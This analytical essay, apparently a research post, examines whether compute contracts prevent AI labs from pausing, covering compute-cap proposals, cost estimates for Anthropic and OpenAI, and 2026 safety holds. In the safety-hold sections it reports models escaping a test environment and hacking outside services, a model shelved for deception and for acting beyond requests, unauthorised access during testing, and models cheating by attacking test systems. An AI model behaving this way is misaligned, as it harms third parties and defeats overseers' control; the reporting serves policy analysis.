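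Labs in Gan's model race even without contracts, so rivalry alone could explain the race. But the model can't show how much of the real pressure comes from rivalry and how much from contracts. Gan assumed that competing labs put half their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. Any other pressure to hurry, including fixed payments, would therefore be counted as part of the contest.

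*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors, but also acknowledges that real races involve more. In a race among five labs, one that couldn't afford to stop might keep the other four going.

### Suppliers and lenders have sunk money too

One objection is that the labs' suppliers and lenders are at least as committed as the labs. A cloud company that has borrowed to build a data centre for one tenant can't easily let that tenant fail. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers have shifted from exclusivity to mutual dependence. If A can credibly threaten to stop paying, its supplier may prefer to accept less, and the contract would then bind A less tightly than the 10 in the example implies.

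Some suppliers are in a weak position to refuse. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, which means lenders see a serious risk of default. He also reports that Nvidia will support smaller cloud companies only once they have their own financing and working capacity. A rival that knew this might doubt that A would have to pay in full, and might more readily believe that A could pause.

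But suppliers' sunk costs can also undermine a pause. Suppose both labs can cancel, and both do. Their supplier is left with idle machines and loans to repay, so it cuts its price. If the price drops below 9, either lab would gain by breaking the pause, because it would earn 13 and suffer harm of only 4. That is 90% of the original price, the same threshold as for resale. Whether the lab or the supplier bears the loss, the pause lasts only if someone outside the race will pay more than that for the machines. A right to cancel would protect the lab's finances, but its rival could still rent the machines.

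Suppliers also keep installing machines that labs have already ordered. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same basic model as Gan's paper, assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever a lab does, so a lab that pauses has more of it when it resumes. In Gan's version, compute doubles every six months, and a lab that halves the share it uses for research takes 22.1 months instead of 18, or 23% longer. If installed compute stayed fixed, the lab would take 41% longer under the same formula. New machines therefore cancel out almost half of the proportional delay. Compute wouldn't keep doubling through a long pause if suppliers lost their customers, but for the first year or two they would mostly be delivering what labs had already ordered.

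Idle machines would tempt labs less as they aged. After the telecom bust of 2001, newcomers could buy long-lived assets at very low prices and use them for years. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI chips wear out or become obsolete too quickly for newcomers to do the same. If suppliers stopped replacing chips during a joint pause, a lab thinking of breaking the pause in its fourth year would find little cheap capacity worth renting.

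## The case that a slowdown can be paid for

A take-or-pay contract fixes what a lab pays for its machines but leaves it fairly free to choose how to use them. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it could use the same chips to answer more customers' requests or to study whether its existing models are safe. For this reason, some people think a slowdown is affordable. They accept that a service shutdown would be very expensive, because the lab would lose its revenue and still have to pay its bills. But they expect a cut in research to cost much less, because the lab could use the freed machines to earn back some or all of what it owes on them.

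Such a switch seems to be allowed under the contract terms that are public, including those between OpenAI and CoreWeave.

The idea appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It lists two uses for compute that a lab takes away from research: earning revenue and studying safety. The think tank IFP proposes something similar, but only once automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move compute and staff from the riskiest work to customers, new applications and safety. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under its plan than it does today, whereas the AI Futures Project wants to cut research soon.

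### How much compute goes to research

The more of its compute a lab uses for research, the more it could sell during a pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research, or about 20% and 80% of the total.

The split is approximate. Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute expense implies that Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on all its compute in the second quarter. It is hard to believe that the company spent the remaining $6.5 billion in the first quarter, when it was much smaller. If the $9.7 billion already includes the cost of serving customers, research took about 75% of it.

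According to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), customers paid Anthropic $16.28 billion in those six months. That is about $6.80 for every dollar the company spent on serving them. A machine moved from research to serving customers could therefore go from earning nothing to earning several times its cost, if there is demand for it.

### The proposal to move compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in November, gives the most detailed plan for doing this. It proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the companies then limit the share that goes to capabilities research.

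A company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and details such as who started the job, which model it used and what data went in. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the company would convert the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also helped with safety. This includes training runs, experiments on better algorithms, and training data preparation. The company would separately estimate how much of its compute sat idle.

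On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each report would include an estimated error rate and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. They want misreporting to have legal consequences. Companies could first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into their financial disclosures.

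Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with an example, which doesn't describe any particular lab:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns leave out a small amount of customer work that also contributes to training. With that work included, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. About 32 of the 45 percentage points cut from capabilities research go to serving customers, so most of the freed compute could earn revenue. The first column is close to Anthropic's reported split.

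The August version went further and suggested that labs use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities research. Labs would have to publish most of the results and code from the safety research, so a lab that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors.

A company with a binding cap would have strong reasons to cheat. It could run experiments on another firm's machines or label capabilities work as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand this pressure, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, or 40% more than it reported.

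A lab could also get around the cap if a friendly customer used its model to generate training data and sold the data back. The August proposal would therefore have labs agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. This would close off one source of better models, but labs could still charge customers for using the machines.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any slowdown short of switching off the chips would need this kind of accounting. Without it, a lab could do forbidden work on machines nobody was watching. Lifland also warns against delaying only the large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime and a lab could apply them all at once when training resumed.

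### How much time the cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress speeds up dramatically. This cap is tighter than the one in their example, so the revenue and delay figures are not for quite the same plan.

They published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail". They also think a year is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. So they wouldn't consider the problem solved even if a lab could easily pay for this slowdown.

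Growth in total compute is probably one reason the delay isn't longer. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a lab that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would regain its original amount of research compute after about 17 months. The contracts that would give a lab more machines to sell would therefore also gradually weaken a percentage cap on research compute.

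The timing is very uncertain too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to surpass teams of the best human AI researchers in 2027, so a cap that began a year late might miss much of what it is meant to slow. But when ronbodkin changed one assumption, about how fast AI gets better at judging the real value of research, the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is longer than the delay the cap is supposed to produce.

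Dario Amodei has proposed a cheaper measure, under which a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days in the AI Futures Project's model. If the lab could sell the model to customers during the wait, it would lose almost no revenue, but it would not free any machines. On these estimates, a cap on R&D compute would delay AI by roughly three times as long and give the lab capacity to sell. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about equal to or slightly better than such waits, and would ideally use both.

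### What each kind of stop would cost Anthropic

The costs below use the earlier figures for Anthropic: revenue of $68 billion a year, compute payments of $70.7 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year after that through 2030, other costs of $23 billion a year, and about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments. They assume that Anthropic raises no new money and gets no relief from suppliers, and they exclude Google's further chips.

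If Anthropic shut down its service completely, it would lose about $5.7 billion of revenue a month and still owe about $5.9 billion a month for compute. The $131 billion it had on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz, would have covered about 22 months of compute at that rate, before any other costs. Adding the money it raised in November extends this to about 42 months at a constant rate, but because the bills grow, the cash would cover about 30 months of compute, or 25 months with other costs included.

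| Stop | Shortfall in the first year | Average yearly shortfall after that | How long $250 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pause: revenue stays flat, freed machines earn nothing | $26 billion | $72 billion | Just over 4 years |
| Research pause: revenue halves at once, freed machines earn nothing | $60 billion | $106 billion | Just under 3 years |
| Full service shutdown | $94 billion | $140 billion | Just over 2 years |

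Even if Anthropic's revenue stayed flat, from late 2027 it would fall $49 billion a year short of the company's compute payments alone. Other costs bring the gap to the $72 billion in the table. Anthropic could therefore pay for a research pause of a year or two out of savings, but a longer one would need extra income.

A release hold differs because it mainly postpones growth. In the earlier example of a six-month hold, lost sales total about $58 billion by the spring of 2029 if Anthropic never recovers the lost growth. That loss is less than a quarter of the company's cash and is spread over more than two years.

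Anthropic could also have saved money on a research pause in 2026 without selling a single extra machine-hour. Of the $9.86 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, $5.0 billion went on short-term contracts, as Rijo reported. If research took 75–80% of the compute that quarter, dropping the short-term contracts and moving machines around would have cut research spending by roughly two-thirds, with every customer still served. The operating loss of $567 million would have become a profit of about $4.4 billion. (The cut in actual computing would have been smaller, because short-term compute costs more per machine.)

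This saving is temporary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own infrastructure comes online. That makes sense for a company that intends to keep growing, but it will leave Anthropic with less compute that it could stop renting. The cost of a later pause will therefore depend more on whether customers want the machines.

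### Whether the freed machines would find buyers

If Anthropic adopted the split in Larsen and Dean's example and kept it through the expensive years from late 2027, customers would get 51% of its compute, or about $60 billion worth a year. To cover total costs of $140 billion, Anthropic would need about $2.35 of revenue for every dollar of compute that served customers. In the first half of 2026 it earned about $6.80 per dollar, so it could cut its prices by about 65% and still cover its costs.

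However, customers would have to buy about six times as much as they do now, so that a 65% price cut roughly doubled their total spending. That is a large increase to expect for models that had stopped improving much, although businesses do keep finding new uses for existing software. IFP expects "huge value" from spreading today's AI capabilities more widely, which suggests that demand could grow without new models. Nobody has tested whether it would grow on anything like the required scale.

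Demand for computing capacity exceeded supply in 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company gives its frontier research first claim on capacity even though this can limit cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Google's cloud revenue still grew by 82% in the year to the second quarter. At about the same time, Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term access to machines. In these conditions, a single lab that moved part of its research compute to customers would probably have sold it quickly, at close to existing prices.

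The price would be much harder to maintain if every leading lab did the same. In the example, the lab ends up with about 2.7 times as much compute to sell to customers. If all the labs tried to sell that much more within a few months, some would presumably start a price war. A lab that slowed down alone could sell while compute was scarce, but its product might become increasingly outdated.

Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher usage and other factors must have added about $6.0 billion, ten times the loss from lower prices. This gives a little support to the view that a lab can sell more without ruining its prices. But the labs were short of compute at the time, and some of the price cuts came with new model versions, which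 a paused lab wouldn't have.

### Whether customers would stay with older models

Even a lab that finds buyers at first may lose them if its rivals continue to improve, as Amodei warned Patel.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind the competition by the third quarter of 2026, which makes that quarter the closest thing to a test of whether a lab can afford a slowdown. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, bringing revenue to $17 billion. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about $28 billion.

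Disappointing models probably don't explain the whole $11 billion, because no company can grow by 144% every quarter for long, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The quarter suggests that a lab that lags somewhat for a few months can lose growth without losing existing sales. But Anthropic was still releasing new models, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a lab that offered nothing new for a year while others moved ahead.

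Anthropic seems pessimistic about stopping alone. According to Mowshowitz, the company's plan depends on getting AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believed this would see a research pause as a threat to its whole business, however well it could sell the freed machines in the first year.

A cap is less dangerous than a complete pause in this respect. In Larsen and Dean's example, the lab keeps 19% of its compute for capabilities research, so it can still improve its products, but more slowly. If all the leading American labs accepted the same cap, none would fall far behind the others, though foreign labs might catch up.

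Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. The US would keep using this advantage if its labs ran more AI for customers instead of training new models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less confident about a purely American slowdown, believing that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The cash in the table wouldn't pay for a pause of that length, so the lab would need either steady sales from older models or changes to its contracts.

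### Whether investors would keep paying

Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to stop a pause. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally chooses the majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its mission and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' profits.

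Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. In *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Ortutay (2026) reported that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more, that borrowing had become more expensive, and that several technology companies had recently abandoned plans to go public. So investors were already nervous before any leading lab had announced a long pause.

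At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue, so a long pause would almost certainly push the share price down. In the short run, the drop would hurt staff and shareholders more than it would hurt Anthropic's ability to pay. Investors' reactions would matter much more if the company had already spent most of its cash before the pause, or if it needed to sign new contracts during it.

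Some investors might welcome an industry-wide slowdown. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that a coordinated slowdown could give labs "financial breathing room", because they have to fund one research cycle after another while building capacity for customers. A lab that spent less on research and sold more could become quite profitable. Hsiao finds that public evidence doesn't establish this as the reason lab leaders have called for a slowdown, though cynics may wonder whether it is.

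### A rougher estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI would find every kind of stop harder to pay for. In a full service shutdown, it would lose all its revenue, which is almost $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. Its Oracle contract alone averages $5 billion a month, though the payments may be lower while Oracle is still building. OpenAI hasn't published its cash balance, so outsiders can't work out how long its cash would last.

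If OpenAI paused research and its revenue stayed flat, its average annual Oracle bill would exceed its revenue by $10 billion. The company would still have to pay Microsoft, Amazon, its other suppliers and its staff.

Selling the freed capacity would help a great deal, but it would not cover all of OpenAI's planned compute spending. Suppose OpenAI currently divides its compute as in the "before" column of Larsen and Dean's example and moves to the "after" column. If customers bought all the extra capacity at today's prices, its revenue would rise to about $134 billion a year. That would cover its payments to Oracle and about $52 billion of non-compute costs, a yearly average based on the earlier estimate from its July plan. But OpenAI planned to spend an average of $171 billion a year on compute from 2026 to 2030. If it kept to that plan, it would fall about $90 billion short each year, even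 on the generous assumption that prices held.

OpenAI already expected to spend an average of $56 billion a year more than it earned, so a research pause on these terms would require about 60% more outside money. It could reduce the gap by dropping any part of the plan that it hadn't yet signed for. How much it could cut depends on the undisclosed exit terms of its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

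Investors would also have more influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because Anthropic raised its money before any pause, while OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's share sale set a benchmark for a potential OpenAI listing, at a valuation below the $2 trillion that some had expected for Anthropic. If OpenAI announced a long research pause before its own sale, it would have to persuade buyers that selling more of its existing models could replace the growth it had planned. OpenAI could much more easily afford a shorter pause, or one that began after the sale.

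## What labs did when safety and revenue conflicted

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or training for safety reasons in 2026, when both already owed their suppliers more than a year's revenue. The main cases are:

| Announced | What the lab held back | For how long | Compute commitments then |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI: an erotic mode for ChatGPT | Indefinitely | At least $550 billion |
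| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | Successors reached customers within four months | About $78 billion through 2028 |
| July–August | OpenAI: part of its training | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | At least $550 billion |
| August | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks, until 3 September | At least $550 billion |
| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | At least $550 billion |
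| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | $900.9 billion |

OpenAI's figure counts only its contracts with Oracle and Microsoft. In these cases, no lab withdrew a model that customers were already using.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos off general sale

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Because attackers could have used the same ability, Anthropic gave a preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own software. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by late July Anthropic had supplied customers with two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although export controls had forced it to suspend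 both for several weeks.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the hold cost. The company's sales still grew by 144% between the first and second quarters. It was also short of computing capacity that spring, and a large new model would have competed with its existing models for that capacity. A lab that can't meet demand for its existing products gives up relatively little revenue by withholding a new one.

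The hold doesn't seem to have put investors off either. OpenAI sent its investors the April memo about its computing advantage after Anthropic had announced Mythos, probably because some of them had begun to prefer Anthropic. Announcing a model too dangerous to sell may have helped the case for buying Anthropic's shares by showing how capable its models had become, whereas *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* predicted that a pause would damage the case for buying a lab's shares.

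Anthropic's compute bills were still fairly small at the time of the Mythos hold. *Two Anthropics*, a blog post from that spring, put its compute commitments through 2028 at roughly $78 billion. The minimums it now owes Google and Amazon began in April and May. The hold therefore shows what Anthropic was willing to do before most of its present obligations existed.

### OpenAI pauses part of its training

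In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this led OpenAI to pause development over safety for the first time.

OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared them to resume one at a time. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to sell. It held back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on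 hold on 1 September.

OpenAI kept selling all its existing models and working on products for customers, so the pause cost it no current revenue. However, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even $15 million is only about two hours of OpenAI's average bill from Oracle, but the estimate excludes the delayed research, which presumably cost more.

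OpenAI also now bears the continuing expense of running automated monitors on its models during training and testing. It estimates that the monitors add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models they watch. A lab with take-or-pay contracts can accept this expense more easily than the expense of idle machines, because the monitors do useful work on capacity it has already bought. But OpenAI was short of capacity, so the monitors used machines that could have served customers or trained models.

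The pause overlapped with a decision about Astra, OpenAI's next major model. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Forlini, OpenAI had promised in that policy to pause development at this level until it had better protections. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release but kept working on others. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model specifically over hacking risks.

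OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and said its protections were good enough for release. It put the model on sale two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI had some evidence for its decision. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping, while OpenAI's previous model refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. The older model tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI itself decided how much evidence was enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The desire to release a profitable model could therefore have influenced OpenAI's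 judgment that its protections were adequate, though nothing public shows that it did.

Both leading labs were preparing to sell shares that August, which might have made them reluctant to pause. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so. Several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. A lab's value depends on its researchers as well as its sales, and researchers can leave far more easily than a lab can cancel a compute contract. Freedman still expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts lasted.

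The release delay probably also cost OpenAI less than it appears to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that within eight days of GPT-6 Astra going on sale, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of the model. If OpenAI had released Astra in early August, it might have had to pause sign-ups sooner and turn away customers for longer.

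### GPT-6.1 Astra never goes on sale

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, by then its head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and did more than people had asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

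OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab giving up a product with a launch date. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks it does without human help. Businesses pay well for that ability, and OpenAI depends on outside investors more than Anthropic does. If large compute bills made it impossible for labs to hold back releases, one would expect OpenAI to have released this model.

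But the hold cost OpenAI little. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited no more than about two months beyond the planned date. At the 77% annual growth OpenAI had projected, a hold that stopped growth entirely for one or two months would have left revenue 5–9% lower, or $2 billion to $5 billion a year on annualised revenue of almost $50 billion. The true cost was probably much smaller, because the models already on sale were so new.

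The timing also brought OpenAI some political benefit. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI made the announcement a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when companies faced new pressure over how people could abuse their models. Releasing a deceptive model a few weeks later could have cost OpenAI more than the lost sales if an accident had led to lawsuits or stricter rules.

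### Anthropic delays its next training run

In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection, but it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had worried OpenAI.

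By November Anthropic had decided that it needed a higher standard for its next generation of models. On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

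Anthropic chose the delay in a month when it owed its suppliers $900 billion, the most it had ever owed them, so obligations of that size don't rule out a voluntary six-week stop. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay may matter much less for safety. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests it sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during that time and use them once pretraining begins. The company also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build stronger ones, which could slow progress more. If Anthropic did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, Lifland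 expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the compute on later stages of training. Another thought that faking a pause after such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment work. That would be a more convincing sacrifice, since the contracts don't stop a lab from reassigning its staff, and compute is less useful for capabilities research when fewer people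 are planning experiments.

In August, when Anthropic still had to persuade investors to buy its shares, it said that it didn't need to pause. The share sale closed on 20 November, and ten days later Anthropic announced a modest delay. That sequence fits the idea that fundraising discourages labs from pausing. But the delay began in November, so Anthropic may well have decided on it before the sale closed. A lab can also reasonably set higher standards for a new generation of models than for the old one.

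### Earlier decisions that favoured speed

Several other decisions weakened safety commitments. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

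Anthropic blamed competition for dropping a promise that could stop its growth. The timing mostly supports this explanation, since the company signed or began most of its largest contracts after February. By then, though, it already had a large contract with Microsoft and had told investors that it planned to spend far more on rented servers. Executives who expected such large bills had a financial reason to drop the promise, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced them.

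OpenAI was rushing its safety tests before it signed its largest contracts. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had limited tests of GPT-4o, then its flagship model, to one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. By then it had signed its first contract with CoreWeave, but that contract was worth less than a twentieth of what OpenAI later agreed to pay Oracle.

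In the summer of 2025, OpenAI also held back a model that anyone would be able to download. It delayed the release twice because it wanted more safety tests and could never recall the model once people had copies, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The delay was easy to accept because a free download brings in little money.

The best-known reports of hurried testing come from before the largest contracts, and most of the public pauses come from after them. If contract payments were the main influence on safety decisions, the order would probably be reversed. But the models became much more dangerous over the same two years, so labs had more reason to pause in 2026 than in 2024. The record is also biased, because labs announce their pauses and have reason to hide the tests they skip. A test shortened in September 2026 might not become public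 for a year or more.

### Advertising and other consumer revenue

OpenAI's move into advertising fits the pressure view better. Altman said at Harvard in 2024 that he regarded advertising as a last resort. OpenAI then agreed to pay Oracle and Microsoft about $550 billion, and in January 2026 it announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman later described expanding into consumer businesses as a hedge against the compute bills, which makes it more plausible that the bills also contributed to the decision to test advertisements.

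The cost of serving free users could instead explain why OpenAI put advertisements in ChatGPT, and other companies have put advertisements in free services without long-term compute contracts. Advertising also affects safety differently from releasing a model that can hack. The main danger is that OpenAI might exploit what users have told ChatGPT in confidence, as Hitzig feared, or design the chatbot to keep people talking.

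OpenAI turned down one source of consumer revenue in March 2026, when it indefinitely postponed the erotic mode for ChatGPT, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Its system for checking users' ages made too many errors, and advisers warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". But investors and staff had also objected, partly for strategic reasons, and OpenAI was dropping other consumer products that year to free compute for coding. The decision therefore shows little about what OpenAI would do when safety and revenue conflict.

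### What the labs say stands in the way

Anthropic published an essay on 4 June arguing that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. But according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Anthropic had given nearly the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause.

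Less than a week later, Amodei called for laws that would let governments block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a law would bind every lab in the country.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later with outside support.

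OpenAI went a little further in August. Altman wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. The company had already paused some of its training. By 9 September it was publicly asking for someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Altman told staff that week that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. He then told Fortune that companies needed to put egos and competition aside, and hinted that a joint plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

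Amodei published his own three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step costs almost no revenue unless the evaluators find something that stops a release. The steps that would directly slow a lab down depend on other companies or governments.

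Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts, including government power to block dangerous training and a waiting period before labs use new models in their own research. The wait would be 60 to 90 days for every lab, compared with Anthropic's current 14. Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, regardless of what other labs do.

On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman described OpenAI's own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.

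Neither company appears to have named its compute bills as an obstacle to slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei talked at length in February about the danger of buying too much compute, and accused unnamed rivals of "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". But he was explaining how Anthropic avoids bankruptcy, and didn't present the bills as a reason it couldn't pause. Reporters have been more willing to make the connection. Axios listed the enormous cost of building AI infrastructure, and the roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to AI, among the obstacles to a slowdown.

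The labs' silence is only modest evidence that the bills don't matter. A company trying to raise money would alarm investors by saying it couldn't afford to stop. Blaming rivals also makes a lab look better, because it suggests the lab would do the right thing as soon as others joined in. But more than a thousand employees signed the July statement, many of them with no role in raising money. They could have mentioned financial commitments without admitting anything about their own company, but they cited competition instead.

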